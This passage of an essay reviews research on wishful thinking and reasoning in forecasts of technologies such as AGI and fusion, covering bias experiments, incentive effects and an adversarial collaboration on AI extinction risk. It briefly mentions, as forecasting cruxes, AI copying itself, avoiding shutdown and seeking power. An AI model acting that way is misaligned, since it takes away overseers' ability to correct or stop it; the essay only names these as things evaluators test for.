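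A person can look mainly for evidence on one side. *Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011) describes an experiment in which people playing the plaintiff in a lawsuit predicted a larger award than people playing the defendant, despite a financial incentive to be accurate. Each side may have concentrated on the arguments in its own favour and remembered those best.

People can also apply uneven standards of proof. *Wishful Thinking*, by the blogger almossawi, gives the example of measuring your blood pressure at home. You write down a normal reading, but if the reading is high, you wonder whether you were sitting properly. That doubt may be reasonable, but it would be just as reasonable about a normal reading. Suppose a fusion enthusiast reads ten encouraging results and ten discouraging ones, checks only the discouraging ones, and finds real faults in four. That leaves ten encouraging results and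 six discouraging ones, even though the encouraging results may have just as many faults.

A subtler mistake is to stop looking too early. Suppose each article about fusion is equally likely to favour "soon" or "not soon". Someone who always reads nine articles will find a majority for "soon" half the time. Someone who stops as soon as the "soon" articles are ahead, and gives up after nine, will find a majority for "soon" about 75% of the time. They would mislead people by reporting only that the evidence they read favoured "soon", but not by giving the exact count, which would show a lead of only one article.

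Wishing and fearing can change what a person believes. *Cheerleading* means saying more than one believes, to support a team, a company or a cause. A fusion executive who privately thinks there is a 20% chance of a plant by 2030 but promises one by then is cheerleading. Cheerleading and wishful belief both mislead a listener who treats the promise as a sincere estimate, but the remedies differ. A cheerleader may give an honest number in private or when money depends on it, whereas someone with a wishful belief will repeat the same number.

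### What the experiments found

The early experiments used games of chance. In 1951 a researcher named Marks asked children whether they expected to draw a picture card from a pack. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half expected to draw one if it would win them a point, but none did if it would lose them a point. In a later version, adults expected the card 61% of the time when it would win points and 48% when it would lose them, a much smaller difference.

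Krizan and Windschitl combined results from 12 groups of adults in studies of whether wanting an outcome makes people more likely to predict it. On average, wanting the outcome multiplied the odds of people predicting it by 2.26, roughly enough to raise the share who predicted it from 40% to 60%. But when researchers asked for a probability or level of confidence instead of a yes-or-no prediction, the average effect was almost exactly zero.

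*The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (Bar-Hillel and Budescu, 1995) reports several studies that found no such effect. People saw a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and estimated the probability of drawing one of the colours at random. Their estimates were no higher when that colour would win them money than when it would cost them money.

The difference probably arises because a person who sees that half the cards in a pack are picture cards knows the chance of drawing one is 50%, but still has to answer yes or no. Since neither answer is more likely, they may as well give the one they hope is right. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, in *The desirability bias in predictions*, later found support for this explanation, which they call biased guessing. This gives assessors another reason to ask how probable a technology's arrival is, rather than whether it "will" arrive.

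These null results are only weak reassurance about technology forecasts, though, because the probability of fusion power can't be calculated like the odds of drawing a card. Experiments with more realistic events have given mixed results. In one of Bar-Hillel and Budescu's later studies, people read about contests such as two firms bidding for a contract. Imagining that they owned shares in one firm didn't change how likely they thought it was to win. Offering them a ticket for a $75 lottery if one side won slightly raised the probability they gave that side. But a similar offer had no effect when people estimated the chance that the American stock market would move by a certain amount.

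Krizan and Windschitl combined five realistic experiments and found that wanting an outcome raised its stated probability by a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect. One of the five suggests how this might happen. William Klein told people that they would win $15 if a particular contestant won a contest at estimating numbers of dots. The prize made no difference to their forecasts until they heard who had won the first of the ten rounds. They then seemed to interpret that small piece of evidence in favour of the outcome they wanted.

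A $15 prize may be too small to produce the kind of hope that people feel about curing diseases or saving their company. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, therefore studied American football fans, who already cared about the results. They asked fans to predict each week's games throughout the 17-week 2008 season, and analysed the 386 who answered in at least 14 weeks. The fans predicted a win for their favourite team in about 69% of its games, but those teams won only half.

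After four months of results, at the end of the season, the fans were as biased as they had been after four weeks. Their predictions for their favourite team did match its wins and losses more closely over time, but they still expected too many wins. A technology enthusiast could likewise learn which projects are most promising while remaining too hopeful about all of them.

The bias was largest in close games. When bookmakers' forecasts implied that a team had an even chance of winning, its fans picked it about 70% of the time. Massey and colleagues describe this as turning a 50% chance into a 70% one, but the fans were choosing a winner rather than stating a probability, so biased guessing could explain some of the result. It can't explain all of it, because the fans' predictions of the points margin were also biased.

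Loyalty is another possible explanation, since some fans might refuse to predict a defeat they privately expected. But the bias also extended to teams fans merely liked, and it rose and fell with how much they wanted their team to win that week. Massey and colleagues think wishing explains this pattern more simply than loyalty does, though they accept that they can't tell from their data what the fans really believed.

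### Hope is weaker than fear

Mayraz tested the effect of hope on financial forecasts by showing 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asking them to predict a later price. "Farmers" would earn more from a high price and "Bakers" from a low one, but both groups saw the same charts and received a bonus for accuracy. Farmers' predictions were £452 higher on average. The gap was more than twice as large on the charts where people felt least certain. This matters for technology because AGI and fusion are much more uncertain than next week's weather.

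But a later attempt to repeat the experiment, *Farmers and Bakers* (Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez, 2022), found the opposite. It used an online sample and somewhat different charts and payments, and its Bakers predicted prices $427 higher than its Farmers did. On average, people expected the outcome that would earn them less. The same researchers found that cattle producers were too optimistic when predicting bull prices, but that this optimism disappeared when the producers received more data about the animals.

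Experiments on the prospect of something bad have produced more consistent results. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 people. In each round, participants said which of two kinds of pattern had appeared on a screen. One kind sometimes led to a mild electric shock or, in later experiments, a loss of money. Participants' answers could not affect whether they were shocked or lost money, so they had no practical reason to favour either kind.

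Across the first four experiments, participants correctly identified 78.1% of the harmless patterns but only 69.8% of the threatening ones. This bias toward seeing patterns as harmless appeared in all four experiments and was stronger when the pattern was hard to make out. In the experiment with shocks, participants also reported how confident they were, and their confidence showed a similar bias. This suggests that the threat had changed what they believed and not just the answer they gave.

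The fifth experiment compared people who could lose money with people who could gain the same amount. Only those facing a loss were biased towards the pleasant answer. Those who could gain were slightly pessimistic, much as Huseynov and colleagues had found.

These results don't fit the common picture of the technology enthusiast carried away by hope. If they apply to technology forecasts, the people most at risk of wishful belief are those who would find a technology frightening and want to believe that it isn't coming. Whether they apply is very uncertain, since participants were identifying patterns seconds before a possible shock, and a forecast about AGI concerns events years away. Most participants showed some wishful bias, but others were biased the opposite way, and these tendencies were fairly stable from one half of an experiment to the other. An assessor therefore can't assume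 that a particular person is wishful because people are on average.

### What paying for accuracy changes

If people were only cheerleading, paying them to be accurate should make the bias shrink. In most of these experiments it didn't:

| Task | Payment for accuracy | Effect on the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no predictions in games of chance (Krizan and Windschitl) | No reward or instruction to be accurate, compared with some | Odds multiplied by 2.31 without and 2.09 with; could be chance |
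| Wheat prices (Mayraz) | Maximum bonus of £1, £2 or £5 | Gaps of £298, £560 and £645; could be chance |
| Patterns that more effort didn't help people identify (Engelmann and colleagues) | Bonus raised by a factor of 20 to 200 | No clear change |
| Coloured dots that people could count (Engelmann and colleagues) | Bonus raised from £0.05 to £10 | Smaller bias among people who sometimes counted |

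When Engelmann and colleagues offered a larger bonus, participants took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder. But trying harder reduced the bias only when it gave them better evidence. Those who always counted the dots were right 88% of the time and showed hardly any bias, while those who never counted were right 73% of the time.

The amounts were small. Fans in the study by Massey and colleagues earned about $10 on average over the whole season. But Engelmann and colleagues cite another study in which rewards of up to $50 did not correct football fans' optimism.

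Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao (2026), in *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking*, suggest that professionals do engage in less wishful thinking when it would harm them more. They find that financial analysts react too little to news when forecasting a company's earnings but too much when forecasting its investment spending, even when the analysts and companies are the same. They explain this with a model in which analysts enjoy believing that their information is better than it is, and indulge that belief more where it does them less harm. The model also predicts stronger overreaction in longer-range forecasts. But it assumes that people weigh the pleasure of a belief against the harm it does them, and the experiments by Mayraz and by Engelmann and colleagues found no sign that they do. Analysts may also have other reasons for treating earnings and investment differently.

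An assessor who offers a reward for accuracy may therefore expose a cheerleader but probably won't correct a wishful belief. Giving the person something they can count is more useful. If an acquaintance is hopeful about AGI, running a trial on 20 of the 100 sample jobs will probably do more than offering £50 for a good guess.

### Do people expect rescue just before they die?

*The Maes-Garreau Point* (Kelly, 2007) proposes a "law" that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. This accusation of wishful thinking is specific enough to check. Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, had collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds into computers. She reportedly found that each person's date fell close to their own seventieth birthday, when they might still be alive to benefit. The writer Joel Garreau had noticed something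 similar about other technologies. Kelly admitted to having done little research to confirm the law, and nobody kept Maes's data.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested a stricter version, in which people expect human-level AI right at the end of their lives. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate when the person would die, only 12, or 22%, fell within five years of the expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over 50 years, 20% would have fallen in that ten-year window anyway.

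The data don't support Kelly's looser version either. Of the 65 predictions in the database that allowed the comparison, 31 put the arrival of AI within the predictor's lifetime, assuming a lifespan of 80 years, and 34 put it later.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* tests the same idea in another way. If people expected AI to arrive just before they died, a 60-year-old would expect it about 30 years sooner than a 30-year-old would. In a later version of the database, the correlation between a person's age and the number of years until their predicted date was −0.017, so age made practically no difference.

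These tests suggest that fear of death doesn't strongly influence AI forecasts. Other kinds of wishful thinking still might, and the Maes-Garreau law may hold for other technologies. AI Impacts points out that human-level AI would not save anyone's life by itself but uploading a mind might, so Maes could have been right about the uploading predictions she collected. AI Impacts also proposes a broader test of whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner.

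### Money, status, loyalty and comfort

Having a stake in an outcome can affect confidence even if the evidence hasn't changed. Mayraz cites a 1968 study in which people at a racetrack became more confident in their horse after they had bet on it. They now stood to gain from a win, but a loss would also show that they had judged badly, and either could explain the change. Investors in a fusion company are in the same position, as is a professor who has spent 20 years arguing that today's AI methods are a dead end.

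The effect of salaries on forecasts is harder to study because people choose their jobs. In an analysis that Armstrong added to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, 54% of predictions by people working on AGI put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. Working on AGI may make people optimistic about it, but optimists are also more likely to choose that work, so either could explain the difference.

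People form loyalties easily, and these can bias their forecasts. Paul Price randomly assigned people to two teams for a game of darts, had each person throw one dart, and asked them who would win a series of match-ups. People rated their own team's players 3 to 10 percentage points more likely to win than the opposing team did. Someone whose friends and colleagues all expect AGI by 2030, or all laugh at the idea, has a much stronger attachment to their group than the dart players had to their teams.

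A date can also be comfortable for the person who gives it. Armstrong and Sotala describe the theory that people predict AI will arrive in 15 to 25 years because that makes their work relevant now, while nobody can prove them wrong during their career. Someone whose skills AI might replace can take comfort in "not in my time" because it removes any need to retrain or worry. Politicians may like that answer for a similar reason.

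Fear can also push forecasts toward earlier dates. Some people expect the worst so that they won't be disappointed, and others exaggerate a danger because they want somebody to prevent it. An assessor therefore can't tell from a person's fear of AGI whether their date is likely to be too early or too late.

### Questions that help, and how they can mislead

Since almost everyone has some motive, an assessor needs to find out whether a person's forecast still responds to evidence, and it helps to ask what would change their mind and by how much. Suppose an acquaintance gives a 50% chance to AGI by 2031 and an 80% chance to AI passing 30 of the 100 sample jobs by the end of next year. If passing would raise their AGI forecast to 55%, then failing must lower it to 30%, because 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 30% = 50%. Someone who confidently expects a sign should therefore lose much more confidence when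 it fails to appear than they gain when it does. An enthusiast who would rise to 55% but drop only to 45% is giving bad news too little weight relative to good news.

This question can fail because people name signs they think will never appear, or forget what they promised. It can also be unfair to someone whose view rests on many small pieces of evidence, because no single piece would change that view much.

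An assessor can check whether a forecaster has revised their forecasts in both directions, though evidence sometimes points one way for years, as AI's test scores did after 2022. A forecaster can also honestly keep pushing a date back. Someone who gives AGI a constant 13% chance of arriving each year will say in 2026 that there is an even chance by 2031, and if it hasn't arrived a year later, they will say 2032. They could do this for a decade without contradicting themselves, though by then they should wonder whether 13% was too high.

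Offering a bet is a good way to identify cheerleaders, who don't believe their own forecasts, but it works poorly on wishful believers, because they will take the bet. In Engelmann and colleagues' second experiment, participants made mistakes about threatening patterns even though these mistakes cost them an expected £0.87, about ten minutes' pay. Refusing a bet doesn't prove insincerity either. Few people want to lock up money until 2045, and nobody can collect on a bet that AI will destroy humanity. An investor in fusion might even bet against it to offset possible losses.

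An assessor can test someone for a double standard by describing how a study was done and asking them to judge it before they see the result. Assessors can also test themselves. Armstrong and Sotala suggest judging non-experts' forecasts without knowing who made them, or asking whether the same forecast would seem more convincing from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. But different standards are sometimes justified. After 70 years of missed dates, a report that a fusion plant has produced net electricity deserves more checking than a report that another plant is late, because the first report is more likely to be wrong.

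Finally, a forecast is unlikely to be wishful thinking if it is unwelcome to the person making it, as when a fusion engineer expects their own project to fail or someone who dreads AGI expects it by 2030. But it can be hard to tell whether a forecast is unwelcome. Predicting disaster can bring attention, donations and the respect of friends, and a gloomy engineer may just be preparing for disappointment.

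### Does a motive refute a claim?

Saying "You only believe that because you own shares in it" explains a belief but doesn't show that it is false. Philosophers call rejecting a claim merely because of its origin the *genetic fallacy*. Roger White's essay *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010) examines when learning the cause of a belief gives a reason to doubt it, and White is sceptical that the cause alone is enough.

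This objection is right about arguments that a listener can check. If a physicist calculates that Helion's reactor would lose more energy than it makes, the calculation is right or wrong whether or not a competitor paid for it. But most listeners can't check the plasma physics and have to rely on what people tell them. A speaker's motive then matters, because it affects how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing if it were false.

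The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose a listener gives a technology a 10% chance of arriving soon, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then hears someone say "soon". An enthusiast would say that with probability 0.9 if the technology were coming soon and 0.8 if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so the odds become 1.125 to 9 and the probability rises only to 11%. A careful person would say "soon" with probability 0.6 if the technology were coming soon and 0.1 if it weren't. That ratio is 6, so the odds become 6 to 9 and the probability rises to 40%.

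The same calculation works for a habitual sceptic, and for people who say the opposite of what they usually say:

| Speaker | Chance of saying "soon" if true | Chance of saying "soon" if false | Listener's 10% after "soon" | Listener's 10% after "not soon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 0.9 | 0.8 | 11% | 5% |
| Careful person | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40% | 5% |
| Habitual sceptic | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18% | 9% |

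"Soon" from an enthusiast and "not soon" from a sceptic are both very weak evidence, because that is what each usually says. But when an enthusiast says "not soon", it is almost as informative as when a careful person says it.

The enthusiast's forecast is weak evidence because the enthusiast is almost as likely to say "soon" when the technology is far off (0.8) as when it is near (0.9). A motive is only one possible reason for this. Someone with no financial stake may say "soon" about everything, and someone with a large stake may still be careful. Demis Hassabis's forecast about the Millennium problems, for example, came from an interested party and still deserved some weight.

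The best source for these probabilities is the person's record of how often they said "soon" about things that arrived and about things that didn't. Without a record, the listener has to guess, and the guess affects the result. If the enthusiast would say "soon" in only half of the false cases, the 10% would rise to 17% instead of 11%.

Adding more enthusiasts helps less than it seems to. Ten who reached their views independently would raise the 10% to about 27%, which is still lower than one careful person would raise it. In practice, enthusiasts read the same articles and talk to each other, so the true figure is lower.

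Public forecasts also come only from people who choose to make them. According to MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to make public predictions, so Armstrong and Sotala's database probably contains too many of them. Suppose that 20 of 100 experts expect a technology soon and half of them say so publicly, while only a tenth of the other 80 publicly say "not soon". The public record then shows ten experts for "soon" and eight against, although 80 of the 100 don't expect the technology soon.

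## What deliberate reasoning adds and when it misleads

A speaker's motive matters less when listeners can check their reasoning. But most listeners can check only part of an argument, and careful people often reach wrong answers, so it helps to know which habits of reasoning make forecasts more accurate.

Deliberate reasoning here means steps a forecaster could put on paper: writing down reasons, starting from a base rate, splitting the question into parts, looking for evidence against the favoured answer, and revising the forecast when news arrives. Researchers have tested each step, mostly on quizzes, sport and short-term politics.

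### Reasons against one's own answer

In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked 68 people to answer ten two-choice general-knowledge questions and say how sure they were. For ten more questions, the same people first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each answer.

| | Ordinary questions | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
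| Correct answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Nearly two-thirds of the fall in overconfidence came from more correct answers and the rest from lower confidence, though the rise in correct answers, taken alone, could be due to chance.

A second experiment tested which reasons mattered. People chose an answer, wrote down one or two reasons, and then stated their confidence. Writing a reason in favour of their answer did practically nothing, probably because people think of one anyway. Writing a reason against it improved their calibration, and overconfidence fell from 7.4 points to 5.2. Writing one of each had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. In that group, the reasons against were often just qualifications of the reasons in favour.

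People found it hard to produce contrary reasons. Of the 66 asked for one, 11 wrote mostly supporting reasons instead, and the researchers excluded them. So listing five reasons in favour of a technology forecast doesn't make it more trustworthy. An independent reason against it, which the writer had to look for, is a better sign that the forecast can be trusted.

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) found that getting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced their bias more than asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The experiments covered how people judge new evidence and how they test their impressions of others. When the evidence was about the death penalty, for example, people were told to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction.

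The method also helps against anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one hears. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts were less swayed by a suggested value after listing arguments against it. Someone who has just read "AGI by 2027" could list arguments against that date before making their own forecast.

Looking for contrary reasons lowers confidence, which is a mistake if the person was not overconfident. *Known Unknowns* (2015) suggests listing what one doesn't know about the question instead. In its experiments, this reduced confidence on subjects where people were too sure and did not change it elsewhere.

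### Training, open minds and small revisions

In a four-year test on real forecasts, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned volunteers to receive either no training or a module of less than an hour on base rates, averaging several estimates, and common biases. Among volunteers working alone, the trained group's Brier scores were better than the untrained group's by 10% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third, and 7% in the fourth. A 10% improvement would lower a score of 0.20 to 0.18, which is worth an hour's work but would not make a poor forecaster good.

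In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of the ten principles they had used. Comparing the question with similar past cases correlated most clearly with accuracy, while the lessons on politics showed no benefit. Forecasters chose which boxes to tick, so this doesn't prove that the comparisons made them more accurate.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) lists open-mindedness, cognitive ability and political knowledge among the traits that predicted accuracy in the project's first two years. Psychologists measure *actively open-minded thinking*, the willingness to look for evidence against one's own view and take it seriously, with a questionnaire, where people can easily agree that one should change one's mind without doing so themselves. In the project's analysis of volunteers working alone in all four years, this measure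 did not significantly predict accuracy.

An assessor can observe how forecasters revise their estimates. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) found that the most accurate forecasters in a forecasting tournament made frequent, small changes. Weaker forecasters tended either to restate their first answer or to make occasional large changes. Someone who moves their AGI date by ten years after a single product launch looks more like the weaker group.

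Revising forecasts doesn't help in every field. Singleton, Reade and Brown, in *Going with your Gut*, followed 150 people who forecast the score of all 380 matches in a season of English Premier League football. When they revised a forecast before the match, they usually made it worse, and their changes to the expected number of goals were too large. Perhaps they were reacting to news that barely affected the result, whereas more relevant news emerges on a political question that stays open for months.

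### What written rationales reveal

Many tournaments ask forecasters to explain their numbers. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, used software to measure two features of nearly 100,000 such explanations, including whether the writer compared the case with similar ones. For example, when asked whether North Korea would launch a longer-range missile that summer, one forecaster only speculated about what its leader does when he feels ignored. Another began to establish a base rate by noting that the last known launch had been in 2017.

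The other feature was *dialectical complexity*, which is high when a writer weighs conflicting views, roughly by using more "howevers". The researchers distinguished it from giving more reasons for one side, or using more "moreovers".

| Correlation with accuracy | 485 paid online forecasters, 2019 | Good Judgment Project, four years |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with similar cases | 0.18 | 0.32 |
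| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |

These correlations are modest: even the largest accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. They also partly reflect effort, because better forecasters wrote longer explanations, which contain more of any feature. However, both features predicted accuracy better than length did.

The software detected whether forecasters had used a comparison more reliably than the forecasters reported it themselves. In the project's fourth year, the software's measure had a correlation of 0.33 with accuracy, compared with 0.15 for the box forecasters ticked to report a comparison. An assessor should therefore look for the comparison itself and ignore a forecaster's claim to have made one.

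Good style is also easy to imitate. The project told some forecasters that it would judge them on how well their explanations followed the training guidelines. They wrote about 21 more words per explanation, but the gain in accuracy was less than half the gain from the training. Karvetski and colleagues built a model to distinguish superforecasters' explanations from those of ordinary trained teams. Given one explanation from each group, it would have identified the superforecaster's only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

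The explanations were short, typically 25 to 85 words. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* points out that nearly all tournaments have 30 or more questions, so it is hard to spend ten hours on each one. We know much less about whether the same features predict accuracy in a hundred-page report on AGI.

### When analysis makes forecasts worse

In 1995 and 1996, Halberstadt and Levine asked self-described basketball experts to predict eight games in the American college tournament. One group listed three reasons for each prediction, and the other went with its gut feeling. According to the statistics magazine Significance, the group that listed reasons got 65.2% right, and the group that went with its gut got 70.4%. Betting odds did better than either, at 78.1%. Listing reasons may have led the experts to think of particular facts about the teams and give less weight to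 the teams' overall records.

Everyone in a given year predicted the same eight games, so a few surprising results could have produced the gap in accuracy between gut feelings and analysis. Langbehn (2023), in *No Evidence That Reasoned Analysis Impairs the Accuracy*, ran five experiments on sports forecasts and found no advantage for gut feelings. The original result therefore gives little reason to distrust analysis in general.

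There is better evidence that working out details before answering the main question can make forecasts worse. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (Kelly, 2015) reports 19 experiments with 10,895 people. Those who also predicted details of a game, such as each baseball team's number of hits, were worse at predicting the winner. Kelly ruled out fatigue and thinking too hard as explanations. Predicting details seems to make people think of less useful facts and so give less weight to more useful ones, such as each team's record.

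Suk and colleagues found the same pattern in 1.9 billion Korean sports bets, according to therapytoronto.ca. People who bet on which team would win predicted the result better than people who bet on the score. Bettors choose their own bets, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the pattern also appeared in laboratory studies that assigned people to one type of prediction.

For fusion, this suggests estimating the date before working out which company will build the first plant, where, and with what fuel. A forecaster who starts with those details may never give enough weight to the long record of missed dates.

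More information can also raise confidence without raising accuracy. In 1965 Stuart Oskamp gave people a psychological case study in four parts and asked the same questions after each part. Their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, but their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%. By the end, more than 90% of them were overconfident, according to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. Someone who has followed AI or fusion for 20 years may likewise have gained more confidence than accuracy.

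### Stories, steps and multiplication

Detail can make an event seem more likely when it should make it seem less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and typically answered 0.14%. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations, and typically answered 0.47%. The second event can't be more probable, because it is only one of the ways the first could happen. But the invasion supplies a cause, which makes the story easier to believe. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the *conjunction fallacy* in 1983.

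Philip Tetlock found a related problem when he had political experts imagine different futures in detail, including several ways in which Canada might break up or hold together. Each future seemed more likely once they had pictured it, and the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%. The open-minded foxes were more prone to this than the hedgehogs, because they could take more of the futures seriously.

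Scenarios do no harm if the forecaster makes their probabilities add up to 100%. In its first year, the Good Judgment Project also tried a scenario-based training module that taught this, and it improved people's scores by 11%.

Another remedy is to break a story into steps and multiply their probabilities. Suppose a fusion plant by 2040 needs a machine that produces net electricity, walls that survive the radiation, a supply of fuel, a licence, patient investors and builders who finish on time. If each has an 80% chance and they are independent, the chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or 26%, which would surprise many people who would accept each 80% estimate.

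Multiplying probabilities can also mislead, because the steps are rarely independent. Suppose there is a 70% chance that fusion is fairly easy, in which case each step has a 95% chance of success, and a 30% chance that it is hard, in which case each has a 45% chance. Each step alone still has an 80% chance (0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 45%), but the chance that all six succeed is now 0.7 × 0.95⁶ + 0.3 × 0.45⁶, or 52%, twice the earlier answer. Early successes show that fusion is probably easy, so after the first five succeed, the sixth has a 94% chance.

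Multiplying the probabilities of each step is always valid if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. People find such probabilities hard to estimate. To judge the sixth step, for example, they have to imagine a world in which five difficult things have already gone well.

An estimate based on six necessary steps may also be too low if other routes don't require all six. If three independent designs each have a 26% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.74³, or about 60%.

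In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50% chance, which put Trump's overall chance at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. The method was flawed because a candidate who has survived four stages is clearly stronger than he looked at the start and should have a better than even chance at the fifth, though one outcome doesn't prove that 2% was too low.

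Splitting a question into the things that must go right tends to lower the estimate, while splitting it into the ways something could happen tends to raise it. Sceptics about a technology usually do the first and enthusiasts the second. It is worth asking each of them to try the other's method and explain any large difference between the two answers.

Experience helps people combine the probabilities of separate steps. *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise* (2016) asked basketball experts at the broadcaster ESPN to estimate a team's chance of winning each game of a play-off series and its chance of winning the series. The experts' series estimates were typically within 5 percentage points of what their game-by-game estimates implied, while novices' were off by 10. But the experts had watched many such series, and nobody has that much experience of technologies moving from the laboratory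 to the power grid.

### Do skilled reasoners only defend their side better?

If clever people use their skill mainly to defend what they already want to believe, an impressive argument would tell a listener little. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this idea in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, a study of 1,111 Americans. Some saw the results of an invented trial of a skin cream:

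| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

(The study did not include the last column.) Patients did better without the cream, though at a glance it seems to work because 223 is the biggest number. People who were good with numbers got this right more often.

Others saw the same figures presented as the effect of gun control on crime, and here politics affected the answers. The most numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, compared with 25 points for the least numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their ability selectively, checking the arithmetic when they dislike the obvious answer.

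In 2021 Emil Persson and colleagues published a preregistered replication, with methods and analysis fixed in advance. People again read the table more accurately when the answer suited them, but the replication did not support the claim that this bias was larger among more numerate people.

The original interpretation also faces a Bayesian objection. People with different politics start with different beliefs about whether gun control works, and it is reasonable to check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one. Prior beliefs shouldn't change what the table shows, but they can affect who bothers to do the division. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand therefore measured people's prior beliefs as well as their politics. In three studies, they found that politics still biased people's reasoning, but no more in cognitively sophisticated people than in others. Sophistication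 did fairly consistently magnify the influence of prior beliefs.

On this evidence, reasoning skill doesn't make people more partisan, though it may help them defend what they already think. Two skilled reasoners, one expecting AGI soon and one not, could study the same test result and each find good reasons to keep their view. An assessor learns more from asking what they believed before, and why, than from judging how well they argue.

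Evidence can change minds even where motivated reasoning seems strongest. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which an AI system talked with people who believed a conspiracy theory and used facts to answer their particular reasons for believing it. Their belief fell substantially and stayed lower, which would be hard to explain if they believed the theory only because they wanted to.

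### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023, after its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had left experts and superforecasters far apart on AI. It recruited 11 experts in relevant subjects who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

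For eight weeks they read, wrote and talked by video. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical concerned participant 31.

| Median estimate | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Each side's estimate changed by about a fifth in relative terms, but the concerned group's was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Little of that change came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun giving AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

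Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, which suggests that neither stubbornness nor misunderstanding explains why their views were hard to shift. The institute had also chosen people because they disagreed strongly, so this result was likely from the start.

The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an organisation like METR would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow a typical pair's disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by 5%. A single question that could be expected to settle the matter would be surprising, because two people who knew of one would probably disagree less already. Most of the participants' disagreement also concerned events long after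 2030.

The institute illustrates a good crux with an event that has a 20% chance of happening. A concerned person whose forecast is 25% would lower it to 6.2% if the event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. A sceptic whose forecast is 1% would raise it to 3.4% if the event happened and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. Either person would learn a lot from such a question, but few questions were this informative to both groups. The concerned group's best cruxes were about AI safety research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

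The groups differed more deeply in their starting points and in the kinds of argument they trusted. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Both are base rates, and the participants could not tell from their forecasting experience which one applied. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were of little use for forecasting.

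The two groups' long-run forecasts were closer than their headline numbers. Both gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and very low human wellbeing, and the median sceptic gave 30%. The sceptics simply expected things to take longer. They typically thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the concerned group typically said 2045.

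Small changes in belief are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when scholars who had taken part in them were asked whether anyone's beliefs had changed, about 34% described some change, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. The projects can still be useful because they show what the disagreement is about. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2026) found that political ideology had very small and inconsistent effects on how readily people update their beliefs, and concluded that broad claims of a strong link were probably unwarranted.

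The AI project shows why assessors shouldn't treat good reasoning as proof of an accurate estimate. Both groups included able people who had worked hard and understood the other side, yet at least one group's typical estimate must be badly wrong.

### Reading a written rationale
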